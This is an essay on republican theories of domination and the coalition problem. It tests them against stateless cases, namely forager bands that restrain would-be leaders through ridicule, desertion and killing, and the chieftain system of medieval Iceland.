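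But no citizen controls the state by this test either. The test also implies that the bathers in Pettit's own example can't rescue a drowning man by linking arms, since no single bather could reach him. Simpson thinks they obviously can, even before anyone has taken anyone's hand. The test should therefore also cover what would happen if several people wanted the same thing and acted together. If the people have power over the state in that sense, the masters have power over the slave in the same sense. Simpson calls the masters' power polyadic domination, meaning domination by many people who are not yet acting as one.

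Keith Dowding had argued in 2011 that any group able to restrain a dominator may also be able to dominate an individual, a closely related difficulty that he named the coalition problem. The problem applies to anarchists as much as to republicans, because anarchists also rely on neighbours who can combine against a bully.

Simpson argues that an equal say in a group's decisions does not protect its members, because a gang can still turn on one of them. He adds that fear of disapproval deters only some thieves and fewer murderers, and that any heavier penalty needs people to impose it. Writing in Ahmedabad, an Indian city still marked by riots against Muslims, he also denies that the danger is remote, and suggests that readers in rich and orderly places underestimate how easily a crowd forms.

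Simpson's argument also applies to Pettit's society of good people, since saints could gang up on somebody if they stopped being saints, even if they had a state. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on civic virtue, the willingness of ordinary people to restrain themselves, and that republicans should stop demanding an external check in every case. This creates a problem for republicans, because a master's kindness might then count as a check. Simpson is inclined to accept this implication and to say that a kind master's slave is wronged by having inferior standing.

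### Who is able to act together

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, concede most of this. They agree that the people must control the state, that in a crisis they would have to do so as a group that has not yet formed, and that self-restraint does not remove domination. But they deny that people who could overpower you if they combined already have the power to do so.

Lovett and Pettit argue that a loose collection of people can act against someone only if each of them wants the group to act, they all know that they share this wish and that the others know it too, and they know of a way to act on it, or at least a way to meet and find one. A group has power over you only if the knowledge and the method would be in place as soon as the wish arose. Madison's large republic makes it harder for such a capable group to form.

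They illustrate the point with a woman who jogs every evening through a city park. Any two people who live near her route could overpower her together, though neither could alone. Suppose two of them would like to attack her. Neither knows about the other, and they have no agreed place to wait. Sounding out a neighbour is risky, because most neighbours would be appalled. So the two men have no power over the jogger, and she has no reason to be especially nice to everybody on the street. If they find each other and make a plan, they become a gang and she needs the law's protection.

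Their contrasting example is a café in the American South early in the twentieth century. A Black customer comes in to buy coffee. The café has no formal rule against him, but all the other customers are white. Each of them knows that if one tells him to leave, the others will not object and will help throw him out if he refuses. They dominate him even if nobody says a word, though they have planned nothing and may never have met.

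The neighbours in the park and the customers in the café may be equally strong and hostile, but they differ in what each person expects of the others. Lovett and Pettit add that a government can make such combinations harder to form, and they quote with approval Simpson's own remark that it is "a triumph of governance" when mob violence becomes unlikely.

The reply is much less convincing about the three masters. Simpson does not say whether each master would know of the others' change of heart, so Lovett and Pettit decline to say that the masters dominate the slave. They admit that a single act of defiance might bring the masters together, and that the slave may have good reason to be afraid. But they say he fears a power the masters may acquire over him, not one they already have.

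To make room for this, they restrict the eyeball test to cases where a power exists. The test is then meant to show whether someone has enough protection against that power, just as fading spots show that a child is recovering only if the child had measles. The distinction between having protection and facing no power is of little use to a slave whose masters need only one conversation to agree to beat him. It works for strangers who live beside a park, but much less well for a household or a village where everybody knows everybody, and most stateless societies have been made up of groups like that.

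Lovett and Pettit argue that citizens of a healthy democracy can act together against an abusive government, because a protester can expect support and civic groups are ready to organise it. The same habits make it hard to recruit anyone against a random individual, because others would condemn the recruiter.

But persecutors do not usually pick their victims at random. Guillery points out that a people's readiness to resist depends on a shared idea of good government, and that they can remain ready to resist even when that idea goes wrong. If they came to believe that good government required oppressing some minority, no higher authority could correct them. In 1874, for example, members of the White League of Louisiana fought an elected state government that they called a usurpation, and they used the same organisation to terrorise Black voters.

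*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium in September, gives the reply a new form. Pettit distinguishes a body that can work out a plan for almost any situation, such as a town council, from a team with ready plans for a few, such as the lifeguards the council hires. The people are like the lifeguards, because their constitution gives them known ways to vote a government out, sue it or demonstrate against it, but no plan for persecuting a citizen. Drivers, likewise, avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, and have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

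This is clearer than the 2019 version because it locates joint power in routines that people already share. It also shows the danger, since some societies have had well-known routines for ejecting or lynching members of a minority. Pettit repeats the café example and grants that a people might use its democratic routines outside the constitution, as Americans did in 1787, and might turn them against some group. He counts this as possible future domination, to be feared in proportion to its likelihood.

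### Good neighbours and good citizens

Guillery has doubts about this defence of popular control, but he does not need to refute it. He asks whether citizens of a republic have any control over the powerful that the good people of the stateless society could not also have.

Pettit first limits the complaint to one-sided dependence. If neighbours depend on one another equally, nobody ranks below anybody else, and he thinks this mutual dependence need not trouble republicans. Good people would agree on rules that prevented great differences of wealth, so if they were also equally strong, their stateless society would contain no one-sided domination. Such domination returns with natural differences, as when a giant lives among people of ordinary size, and with organised groups that no individual can match, such as a large guild.

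A state could restrain both the giant and the guild, but it is also an organised group, and a stronger one. Guillery therefore asks what makes the state safer for a weak person than the giant was.

Pettit does not think separating the branches solves this problem. It restrains each official, because no president or judge can do much alone, but not all of them acting together. If enough officials in the right positions wanted to persecute someone, they would already have the offices, procedures and staff to do it, and they could repeal or override any constitutional guarantee in the way. Divided offices make it unlikely that so many officials will want the same bad thing. But the giant in the society of good people was also very unlikely to hurt anyone, and Pettit's objection was that a low probability of harm is not enough.

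A republican could use Lovett and Pettit's conditions to argue that officials who belong to rival parties and distrust each other may not know who would join in an abuse, so perhaps they are not a capable team. This argument is somewhat plausible for a secret conspiracy, but less so for a legislature, whose members regularly meet and count votes. Guillery holds that a state's officials, unlike joggers' neighbours, already have the means to coordinate.

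The state's advantage must then come from popular resistance. Here too, Guillery argues, the individual is in the same position with a state as without one. A citizen whom the state singles out can stop it only if many others come to her aid, like group A in Weingast's model. In the valley with the bridge, a neighbour whom the family turns away also needs the others' help. Because they are good people, they would help, and everyone would know it. They could also agree in advance how to do it.

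By Lovett and Pettit's own standard, the valley is a capable team. The threat of resistance is therefore enough to stop the family from dominating the valley if and only if it is enough to stop a state from dominating its citizens, so the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer the republic.

Pettit's 2026 paper does not discuss Guillery's argument, but it answers a related one. Kolodny claimed that the people must have power over individuals, because they could always stop checking the state and let it act against someone. Pettit replies that a plan to check the state does not imply a plan to stop checking it, just as drivers who follow the rules of the road have no joint plan to abandon them. This seems right as an answer to Kolodny, since the people do not command the state to persecute anyone.

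But the victim is in trouble even without a joint plan if each of her fellow citizens separately decides to stay at home. Guillery objects to this dependence on other people turning up, and distinguishing between kinds of plan does not remove it.

The thought experiment also won't persuade anyone who measures freedom differently. Kolodny thinks republicans are really objecting to inferiority, not to exposure to someone's power. Pettit illustrates the difference with Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald could solve the problem through complete goodwill, by refusing to use or endorse his power, whereas on the republican view Nora would still need the law to change. Kolodny wants protective laws for actual marriages and workplaces, but by his measure a society of thoroughly good people would seem to have little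 need for them.

Guillery says he does not object to the empirical case for the state, and he does not recommend that anyone dismantle a state. He also notes that trying to approximate an ideal can be dangerous. He claims that if we need a state to be free, this is because of how people and resources happen to be, and that we should regard the state's power with some ambivalence.

In a footnote, Pettit observes that constitutional checks seem to improve a citizen's position when they make abuse less likely, even if the state could still abuse her. He infers that people care about how likely interference is, as well as about who has the power to interfere. This footnote matters more for real societies than his main argument does, because most people are not saints and most of what any check can do is make abuse unlikely.

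### Is the state like gravity?

Kinna and Prichard criticize the empirical case, objecting that republicans treat the state and private property as natural when both are human institutions. They point out that Pettit likens living under a state to living with "gravity" or "the laws of physics", and calls a regime of private property "akin to the natural environment".

Pettit fears that without a state the rich will get richer and the poor will lose their liberties. Kinna and Prichard reply that wealth accumulates in this way because of exclusive private ownership, which states enforce. If they are right, the empirical case for the state is close to circular, and without such ownership its defenders would need another reason for it. They add that Pettit offers a false choice between the state and lawlessness, and so overlooks arrangements such as Proudhon's negotiated rights of use.

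Pettit has partly retreated on the state. He now says that everyone has to live under some state as a matter of "historical necessity", and that this is not a sign of any particular state's power. In a 2026 footnote he says that Kolodny "rightly mocks" one of his earlier attempts to make this point. On this account, a state dominates people simply because they live in it only if it conquers them or forbids them to leave.

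The republican position does not depend on the comparison with gravity. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit names a stateless order as a conceivable arrangement for the world, at the opposite extreme from a world state. He says that theorists must start from assumptions about what is feasible, but he does not say that a stateless order is impossible by nature. People made the system of states, but nobody may now be able to unmake it.

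That is a good answer to the charge of mistaking institutions for nature, but it is a weaker claim than the one about gravity, which holds everywhere. Whether people can live without a state may vary with the place and the century, and evidence can settle the question in a particular case.

Republicans have a better answer about property than the phrase "natural environment" suggests. Lovett and Pettit list ownership among the basic liberties, but they say that its legal form may vary with culture and technology. In the 2026 paper, Pettit argues that some injustices have no culprit, and that complaints about them go to the state because it can put things right. The state should make sure that nobody's poverty lets another person extract a contract that amounts to domination. On this reading, the comparison with the environment means that nobody in particular decided who owns what, though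 it may still be changed.

Taxes and welfare payments would not satisfy Kinna and Prichard, because both leave an owner's exclusive rights in place. Some republicans would also have the state redistribute ownership and control of workplaces, but to Kinna and Prichard this merely transfers the owner's dominion to the state. Republicans reply that citizens can control a state more easily than workers can control an employer, but slavery and its aftermath in the United States show how badly that control can fail people who have no vote.

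Kinna and Prichard also overstate their case when they say Pettit needs a state only because of how private property works. People have dominated others through physical strength, more relatives, better weapons or a reputation for sorcery, none of which requires legal title to property. Abolishing exclusive ownership would remove one source of domination but leave these others. Kinna and Prichard's 2019 article does not set out an alternative to the state, though their later work on anarchist constitutions does.

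In the 2026 paper, Pettit makes one concession directly relevant to the anarchists' hopes. He still holds that law is necessary in general to prevent domination between citizens, and that goodwill is not enough. But he now says that while law must define the basic liberties, it need not defend them in every case. Social norms, the desire for others' good opinion, or the prospect of ostracism may be "manifestly enough" to stop a richer person from using certain powers.

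Pettit does not say which powers, or how large a society could rely on such pressure. The important point for anarchists is that he counts it as protection, since a bully who fears ostracism is restrained by other people and not only by his conscience. Simpson's doubt still applies, because disapproval alone rarely stops a determined thief, and heavier penalties need people willing to carry them out.

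## Forager bands: restraining would-be leaders by public criticism

Pettit concedes that fear of ostracism can restrain a powerful person, but this does not show how far any group has managed with that alone. The closest thing to a test comes from foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. Many that anthropologists met in the twentieth century lived in bands of a few dozen, without police, and their leaders could give advice but not orders. These bands still had men who might have become tyrants, including some who hunted far better than others, some who had killed people, and some who had many relatives behind them.

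### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Chimpanzees and gorillas live in hierarchies, and so do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, yet many small human societies have no one in charge. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that people in these societies keep themselves equal on purpose, whereas one common explanation was that nomads own too little to fight over. In his account, each person would rather not have a boss, so the rank and file act together to hold down anyone who tries to become one. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers dominate the would-be leader. Boehm describes the whole community as a coalition that serves as a "watchdog" and will use force if it must.

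Boehm's 1993 survey drew on ethnographies of 48 small societies around the world, some of them farmers or herders. He found followers deliberately restraining their leaders in many different environments and economies, which counts against the idea that poverty or a harsh climate produces equality by itself. But ethnographers seldom set out to record such behaviour, and a band may go a generation without killing anyone. The survey is therefore better evidence of which sanctions people have used than of how often or how effectively they used them.

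The mildest sanction is ridicule. In *The Forest People* (1961), Colin Turnbull described a hunt by the Mbuti of the Congo's Ituri forest, who string their nets together in a long arc and drive animals into them. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's. That evening the others called him an animal, and a young man refused to give him a seat. When Cephu protested that he was a chief, someone replied that the Mbuti had no chiefs and told him to go and be one somewhere else. Cephu's few families could not hunt with nets on their own, so he apologised and gave up his meat.

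People can also refuse to obey. The anthropologist Pierre Clastres retold the story of Geronimo, the Apache war leader. After Mexican soldiers killed his mother, wife and children in the 1850s, many Apaches followed him to take revenge. Once they considered the deaths avenged, most stayed home when he proposed more raids, and he sometimes set out with only two or three men.

Followers may desert a leader altogether. Claude Lévi-Strauss, who visited the Nambikwara of Brazil in the 1930s, found that families left a chief who demanded too much, took too many women for himself or failed to find food. If enough of them joined other bands, he had to give up his position and join another band himself.

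Expulsion is rarer. In the 1990s, villagers at Xamsa in Namibia refused to share food with one family, and asked a visiting anthropologist not to give them anything either, until the family moved away.

The last resort is killing. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded a case among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari Desert whom older books call the !Kung. A man called /Twi had killed at least two people. Others ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one man put it, he looked like a porcupine. After he died, women as well as men stabbed the body with spears so that no one person bore the responsibility.

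### Insulting the meat

The best-known example of ridicule was aimed at Richard Lee himself. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969) describes how he bought an ox weighing about 1,200 pounds to thank the Ju/'hoansi who had put up with his research. He estimated that it would give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat. For the next ten days, visitors told him that it was a bag of bones, and one warned that people would fight over so little food. Lee could not find a second animal and considered spending Christmas alone in the bush. On Christmas Day, a man called /gaugo cut into the breast and found about two inches of fat, but still insisted that the ox was a wreck. Everyone except Lee rolled on the ground laughing.

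/gaugo explained that they treated their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed something large must sit quietly until somebody asks what he saw, and then say that it was nothing, or perhaps something tiny. The people who go to carry it home complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones, and he has to agree with them. Another hunter, Tomazo, said that a young man who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief and of other people as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill someone. "This way we cool his heart and make him gentle," he said.

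The custom is close to republican thinking because people insult the good hunter before he has done anything wrong, without waiting to find out whether he will be a kind master.

Public criticism worked less well on Lee. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut people off for a few days when they would not cooperate. The joke embarrassed him and taught him something about his own gifts, but he still had the tobacco. He also had two months' supply of canned food, so he needed the Ju/'hoansi much less than a Ju/'hoan hunter does, who relies on his neighbours for company and for meat when his own hunting fails.

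### Who criticised whom

One feast cannot show how often people do this or whether it changes anybody's behaviour. Polly Wiessner (2005), in *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, analysed her notes on 308 conversations, about half from 1974 in Botswana and half from 1996 and 1997 in Namibia. She wrote down everything said during set blocks of time when more than three people were talking, whatever the subject. People voiced praise in 22 conversations and criticism in 171. The sample was not random, one offence could set off several conversations, and she left out talk among people who were drunk, so the proportions are a better guide than any statistical test.

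Complaints about neglected relatives were the most common, and usually one person made them alone. Showing off, which Wiessner calls "big-shot behavior", accounted for 29 of the 235 offences, and a group of at least three people criticised the offender in every case. Groups also dealt with nearly all the drunkenness, troublemaking and withdrawal from the community. People rarely criticised the merely lazy, who found it harder to marry or to attract exchange partners.

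Men and women criticised about equally often, but men were the targets four times in five.

| Who began the criticism | Aimed at men | Aimed at women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 6 |
| Women | 50 | 22 |

Wiessner gives several reasons for the difference. Men showed off and caused trouble more often, and they brought home the large animals that everybody wanted a share of. Men also avoided criticising women because a husband might fight back. When a man was stingy with meat or sleeping with the wrong person, other men often left it to women to criticise him.

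She also asked Ju/'hoansi which of their neighbours were "strong", meaning skilled and influential. Strong people were criticised about twice as often as average people, mostly for disruptive behaviour, land disputes, showing off and failing to share. They also started more of the criticism, but average and weak people rebuked them to their faces. Strong people were expected to take criticism well, and some got drunk or made fools of themselves to show that they were no better than anyone else.

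The visible results were modest. In 39% of cases the target heard the criticism but showed no obvious response, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of those complaints changed anyone's conduct. Of 124 cases of group criticism she examined closely, 18 led to reform or a promise of it, and 11 had bad consequences for the critics, such as tension or a break in sharing. These figures probably understate the effect, because they don't count a hunter who keeps quiet about his kill for fear of mockery.

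People joked about two men who kept showing off, but within days they were complaining harshly. They refused to share meat with one of the men, who left for a few weeks. The other slaughtered one of his few cows and handed out the meat. A village leader in the 1990s lasted longer, although younger people and the owners of the land wanted to remove him. They complained, among other things, about how much tea and sugar he consumed in secret. Whenever his reputation reached a new low, he killed a large animal, shared it and recovered his influence, and he remained leader until he died.

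Group criticism can easily become persecution, but the Ju/'hoansi had habits that made this less likely. Everyone present joined in the criticism in only 43 of the 128 group cases. Some held back because they disagreed, and others so that the offender would still have enough friends to stay in the camp. The recognised owner of the land, usually the most respected person present, held back in 28 of 45 conversations. Nobody punished people for holding back. When someone complained out of plain jealousy, others told them to be quiet.

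These habits did not protect everyone. The people whom Ju/'hoansi drove out were mostly not would-be chiefs. The Xamsa family left because of the wife's drinking, her affairs with men from neighbouring Bantu-speaking peoples, and her unruly children. In 1974 a group hounded out another woman for similar relationships, and she later died. Ju/'hoan men resented such affairs because Bantu men took Ju/'hoan wives but Bantu women rarely married Ju/'hoan men. By contrast, one of the best hunters in the area, whom people believed guilty of incest, went into exile in the nearby hills with his family. By 1996 he was again a respected member of the community.

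### Why it was cheap to restrain people

The villages Wiessner studied held 20 to 40 people, and about seven adults took part when a group criticised someone. Nobody could hoard meat for long without the whole camp knowing. Each critic knew what the others thought because they had discussed it around the fire, so a band can nearly always act together.

Wealth gives nobody much of an advantage. People who move several times a year own only what they can carry, and meat soon spoils in the heat, so a successful hunter can't build up a surplus with which to hire followers. He is better off sharing the meat with his neighbours and eating from their kills later.

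Weapons were easy to get, and every man had them. James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, pointed out that any Hadza man could kill another, however strong, by ambushing him with a poisoned arrow or attacking him in his sleep. Bullying was therefore dangerous, and danger is one of the things that reduces domination in Pettit's formula.

People could also leave easily. Ju/'hoansi kept up exchange partnerships with people as far as 150 km away, whom they could visit for months when food ran short or a quarrel turned nasty. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025) coded 666 observations from ethnographies of four African forager groups and found that moving between camps was one of the main ways people preserved equality. In the three groups that mostly ate food soon after getting it, people also formed coalitions against anyone who behaved as a superior.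 The fourth group invested more in future harvests and used fewer of these methods. The researchers chose Africa because its foragers are among the most consistently egalitarian, and because their first, worldwide search had found mostly descriptions of hierarchy.

When these conditions disappeared, the restraint weakened. From 1959 a South African administrator gathered people at Tsumkwe in Namibia, which offered a school, a clinic, wages and permanent water. As many as 900 Ju/'hoansi were living there by 1973, and within a few years drunkenness and violence were common. Some people used their old partnerships to escape for months. No Ju/'hoan chief seized power, but according to Wiessner, homicide rose enormously between 1993 and 2003, and offenders "walked away with few consequences". She thought intervening had become too dangerous even for people who would once have done it. The government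 began backing councils of traditional leaders.

### The men who kill the bully

The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham accepts much of Boehm's account but draws a darker conclusion. He argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that language allowed weaker men to agree in secret to kill a violent one, with little risk to themselves. Over perhaps 300,000 years, he thinks, such killings removed so many hot-tempered men that humans evolved to be calmer in everyday encounters than chimpanzees are. But men who could kill a bully this way could also kill anyone else, including a thief, a suspected sorcerer or a woman who broke their rules. Wrangham calls the result "the tyranny of the cousins", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Ernest Gellner.

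This is the coalition problem, with evidence from societies that actually faced it. The evolutionary part is hard to test because planned executions rarely leave recognisable archaeological traces, but the political part is easier to check.

Among the Tiwi of northern Australia, whom C. W. M. Hart and Arnold Pilling described in 1960, men promised their daughters in marriage at birth, usually to older men who could be useful to them. Successful elders had many wives, while most men in their twenties had none. A widow had to remarry at once. No single Tiwi ruled the others, but the older men as a group controlled the women's lives and made the young men wait to marry. According to Singh and Glowacki's *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), inequality of age and sex is the most common departure from equality among mobile foragers, and the usual authorities are older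 men acting together.

The Ju/'hoansi look better by this measure. Women there criticised men freely, and parents who arranged a girl's first marriage often had to let her out of it if she resisted. But every killer in Lee's records was a man, so a woman was protected by other people's talk and by male relatives armed with arrows. In Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa* (1981), the life story of a Ju/'hoan woman, the husband of Nisa's young daughter kills the girl after she refuses his advances. A headman of the Tswana, the cattle-keeping people who governed the area, made him pay compensation in goats. Unmarried young adults drew more criticism in Wiessner's sample than any other age group, and the elderly drew almost none.

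Boehm's own summary leaves room for domination within the family. In a passage from his book quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hail Christopher Boehm*, he says that early humans lived as equals and that "outside the family there were no dominators". Wives and daughters were dominated mostly within the family.

Killings were also frequent for such small populations. Lee counted 22 among the Ju/'hoansi of the Dobe area between 1920 and 1955, a rate he put at about 29 per 100,000 people a year, roughly three times the American rate when he published the figure in 1979. Only a few were executions such as /Twi's. Many followed from feuds, and the dead were often bystanders. From 1948 the Ju/'hoansi could take quarrels to a Tswana headman, and Lee found that many preferred his court to the risk of a fight. This supports the republican side, since people who were good at restraining each other still wanted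 an outside judge for the worst disputes. Wiessner's villagers used Tswana courts in the 1970s and Namibian courts in the 1990s, so the later evidence about them comes from people who could turn to a state.

Bruce Knauft found a far worse record among the Gebusi of New Guinea, who gardened as well as hunted. They had no strong leaders and prized good company, yet homicide accounted for nearly a third of adult deaths between 1940 and 1982. Most victims were people their neighbours suspected of sorcery. The community could act together against people it thought dangerous, and there was no higher authority to reject a false accusation.

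### Equality, and what people mean by it

Recent work has tried to distinguish societies that restrain bosses from societies whose members are equal. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, review groups that anthropologists call egalitarian and find them often unequal in seven respects, including physical ability, social connections, leadership, gender, age and number of children. They propose calling a society egalitarian when circumstances let most of its members secure their own food, status and autonomy. They argue that people resist bosses mainly because they care about their own standing. Meliou and Ramoglou, in *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, reply that the same circumstances do not give everyone the same chances, because the overlapping groups a person belongs to affect how well they can use those circumstances. The definition does require this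 only for "most" members, so a society could meet it even if some people, such as the Tiwi bride, were excluded.

An experiment with the Hadza suggests that this kind of equality depends little on generosity. Stibbard-Hawkes and his team gave participants more or fewer items than a partner and allowed them to give or take. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that 40.9% shared when they had more, while 30% took still more. Of those who started with less, 58.8% took from the partner, often beyond an equal split. The outcome was roughly equal only when the person with less could take. In ordinary Hadza life, the equivalent is someone at the next fire saying that you have a lot and should share it.

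A republican has reason to like this practice, because a poor hunter can demand a share and expect others to think him right, so he doesn't depend on the good hunter's kindness. The old and disabled are less well placed. Among the Ju/'hoansi, groups usually raised complaints about neglected relatives on behalf of people too weak to make themselves heard, so the weakest depended on others being willing to speak for them.

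McCall and Widerquist's *The Evolution of Equality* (2015) adds that foragers vary in how much effort they put into maintaining equality. Some groups firmly enforce strict sharing rules, which causes a good deal of tension. In others, people have similar wealth and rank without much policing. The second kind of group provides little evidence about whether public criticism works, since there may have been nobody to restrain.

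### Were early humans like this?

Boehm thought that nearly all humans lived as political equals until about 12,000 years ago. Singh and Glowacki think that early societies were much more varied. They list foragers in 34 regions who stayed in one place for much or all of the year, many of whom had large settlements, hereditary rank or both. The Calusa of southern Florida, who lived mainly on fish and shellfish, had 50 to 60 villages, collected tribute and obeyed a hereditary ruler when the Spanish met them in the 1500s. Boehm left settled foragers out of the 150 societies he considered suitable for reconstructing the distant past. Singh and Glowacki reply that farmers and states have since taken most of the rich coasts and river valleys where such people lived, and that humans were eating shellfish regularly by about 160,000 years ago.

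Their doubts extend to the Ju/'hoansi. A 1928 report described hereditary male leaders with "considerable influence", but in the 1950s Lorna Marshall found leaders in one area who mostly voiced what the group had already agreed. Between the two accounts, Tswana headmen had taken control of much of the land, and many Ju/'hoan families had become clients of cattle owners. Some of the equality that Lee and Wiessner saw may therefore have arisen because outsiders had taken over the leaders' work. However, the 1928 report describes influence and does not show that anyone obeyed a leader against his will.

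This is compatible with Boehm's account of how a band handles an ambitious man, but it weakens the claim that humans lived this way for most of their history. It also shows more clearly how much it matters that people can leave. In one explanation that Singh and Glowacki discuss, a group holding a rich fishing ground can exploit its poorer neighbours up to the point where the neighbours would do better to leave. The group can demand little if other places are as good, but a great deal if the neighbours would otherwise go hungry, and mockery will not dissuade its members.

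### Clastres and the society against the state

In *Society Against the State* (1974), based largely on the native peoples of lowland South America, Clastres argued that the institutions of stateless peoples worked to stop a state from forming, and he denied that these peoples were at an early stage on the way to having one. An Amazonian chief had to make peace, give away his goods and speak well, and in return he often had several wives. People pointedly ignored his daily speeches. His privileges left him in debt to the group, which could always ask for more presents, and if he tried to command he lost his position or his life. Clastres also argued that painful initiations taught every young man that he was worth no more and no less than the others. He later added that constant small wars kept communities separate and so prevented anyone from uniting them.

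Clastres's argument that stateless societies organise to prevent a state from forming appeals to anarchists because it makes statelessness an achievement. Critics have asked how people could organise against a state they had never seen. The anthropologist Philippe Descola argued that Clastres neglected the power of shamans, whose reputation for curing and killing could give them more influence than any chief. Archaeologists have since found large, ranked settlements in the Amazon from before the European conquest, and some of the small groups that Clastres admired may descend from survivors of epidemics and slave raids.

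David Graeber, an anthropologist and anarchist, objected in *Fragments of an Anarchist Anthropology* (2004) that Clastres praised the equality of societies in which men used gang rape to punish women who broke gender rules. Graeber suggested that this violence might also explain how people could resist arbitrary power they had never known. The men may have understood such power well because they exercised it over their wives and daughters, and they may have refused to let anyone exercise it over them.

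In *Farewell to the Childhood of Man*, Wengrow and Graeber argue that many foragers had lived under both hierarchy and equality, because people in strongly seasonal environments moved deliberately between the two over the year. On the North American Plains, for example, warrior societies policed the great summer buffalo hunts and could whip a man or destroy his property if he frightened the herd by going ahead alone. When the camps broke up for the winter, the societies' authority lapsed. Cheyenne and Lakota hunters therefore had experience of taking orders, but knew they could stop within a few months.

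## Medieval Iceland: chieftains competing for followers, 930–1262

Ridicule and desertion restrained leaders in camps where people lived close together. Medieval Iceland was a much larger stateless society, with perhaps 60,000 people around 1100, living on farms about a kilometre apart on average. Norse settlers began arriving about 870, some to escape the king who was subduing Norway. From 930 until 1262, Icelanders lived under one law and one system of courts, with no king, army or police. Market anarchists treat this commonwealth as proof that rivalry among leaders can keep each of them in check. It is also a well-documented case of that rivalry failing, because by the thirteenth century a few families were fighting for control of the whole island.

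### Law without an executive

The Althing, an open-air assembly in the south-west, met for about two weeks every summer. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, counts only one public official in the system, the law-speaker, who recited a third of the laws each year and had no power to enforce them. Chieftains voted on new laws and named the farmers who would sit as judges. From about 965 each quarter of the country had its own court at the Althing, and a court for deadlocked cases followed about 1005. Groups of three chieftains also held a local assembly each spring.

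A chieftaincy was a privately owned set of rights, mainly to vote on laws and name judges. Byock's *Viking Age Iceland* (2001) describes men inheriting, buying, sharing and giving away these rights. Each partner in a shared chieftaincy could call himself a chieftain, so there may have been more than twice as many chieftains as chieftaincies.

Every independent farmer had to follow a chieftain, but he could choose any in his quarter who would have him, and he could leave by saying so before witnesses at the proper time of year. Because a chieftain's rights did not cover a territory, two neighbours might follow rivals. Families tended to pass the office to the ablest male relative rather than automatically to a son, since a chieftain had to be energetic to keep his men (Jakobsson 2016, *From Charismatic Power to State Power*). Some chieftains who lost their followers sold up.

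### A shepherd's death

*Hrafnkel's Saga* tells how this system could bring down a tyrant, at least for a while. Hrafnkel, a chieftain in the east, kills his shepherd for riding a horse he has forbidden anyone to ride. The shepherd's father, a poor man named Thorbjorn, asks for damages. Hrafnkel offers to keep him in comfort for life, but Thorbjorn wants arbitrators to settle the matter. Hrafnkel refuses because that would make them equals. He is a clear example of what republicans mean by a generous master.

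No official will prosecute, and Thorbjorn is too weak to do it himself. Under Icelandic law, a claim for a killing or a wound belonged to the victim or his heirs, who could transfer it by handshake to anyone willing to pursue it. Thorbjorn gives his claim to a nephew, Sam, who knows the law and has some money. Sam rides to Hrafnkel's farm with witnesses and summons him to the Althing in the required wording. A plaintiff also had to call a panel of the householders who lived nearest the scene to state the facts, and a procedural mistake could lose him the case.

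At the Althing, one chieftain after another declines to help Sam, until two brothers from the far north-west lend him their followers. The men crowd around the court so tightly that Hrafnkel cannot get close enough to defend himself, and the judges make him a full outlaw. A full outlaw lost his property, nobody could lawfully feed or shelter him or take him abroad, and anyone could kill him without penalty.

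The winner had to enforce the judgment himself, so two weeks later Sam and the brothers from the north-west surprise Hrafnkel in bed. They hang him by the heels while they hold the court that divides his property, but let him live. Sam takes over the farm and the chieftaincy. Hrafnkel moves to another district, treats people better and gathers new followers. After six years he kills Sam's brother and takes everything back. Sam's north-western allies live too far away to help him again, and Hrafnkel dies respected.

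Much of this is probably invented, since the saga dates from the thirteenth century and describes events in the tenth. But the outcome of better-documented quarrels also depended on who supported each party. Sigurðsson found in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* that a farmer in dispute with another chieftain's follower normally went to his own chieftain, who took over the case. Whether the farmer was in the right mattered less, because a chieftain who turned him away would show his other followers that they could not rely on him.

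Courts seldom settled such disputes. Chieftains used the courts to put pressure on opponents, then accepted the judgment of arbitrators, who were usually other chieftains. Around 1180, for example, the wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Sturla Thordarson, and wounded his face. Páll let Sturla name his own compensation, and Sturla demanded the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful man in the country, who got the sum down to 30. Jón placated Sturla with gifts and an offer to bring up his young son Snorri. Sigurðsson thinks arbitration usually ended quarrels within weeks or months, and concludes that controlling it gave chieftains great power over farmers.

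### Friedman's case for competition

David Friedman, an American economist and market anarchist, studied these institutions in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law: A Historical Case* (1979). Economists were then debating whether private parties could enforce criminal law for profit, and Iceland seemed to have done so for three centuries.

Friedman argues that Iceland's legal system discouraged the strong from ignoring verdicts and preying on the weak. A victim could sell his claim, so an attacker could not count on his victim's weakness. Anyone who defied a verdict became an outlaw, and friends who fought for him committed new offences against other people, which enlarged the coalition against him. Chieftains were also constrained, because their followers could switch to a competitor, and a chieftain without followers could neither win lawsuits nor defend himself. Friedman later cited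 Iceland in support of his own proposal for a modern society without a state.

The reasoning holds as long as the claimant can find someone strong enough to match the offender. *Chiefly Consumption in Commonwealth Iceland* (Durrenberger, 1988) says that most recorded decisions at the Althing depended on how much force each side had brought and hardly at all on guilt or procedure. In the saga, Sam wins only because two brothers with nothing at stake decide to help.

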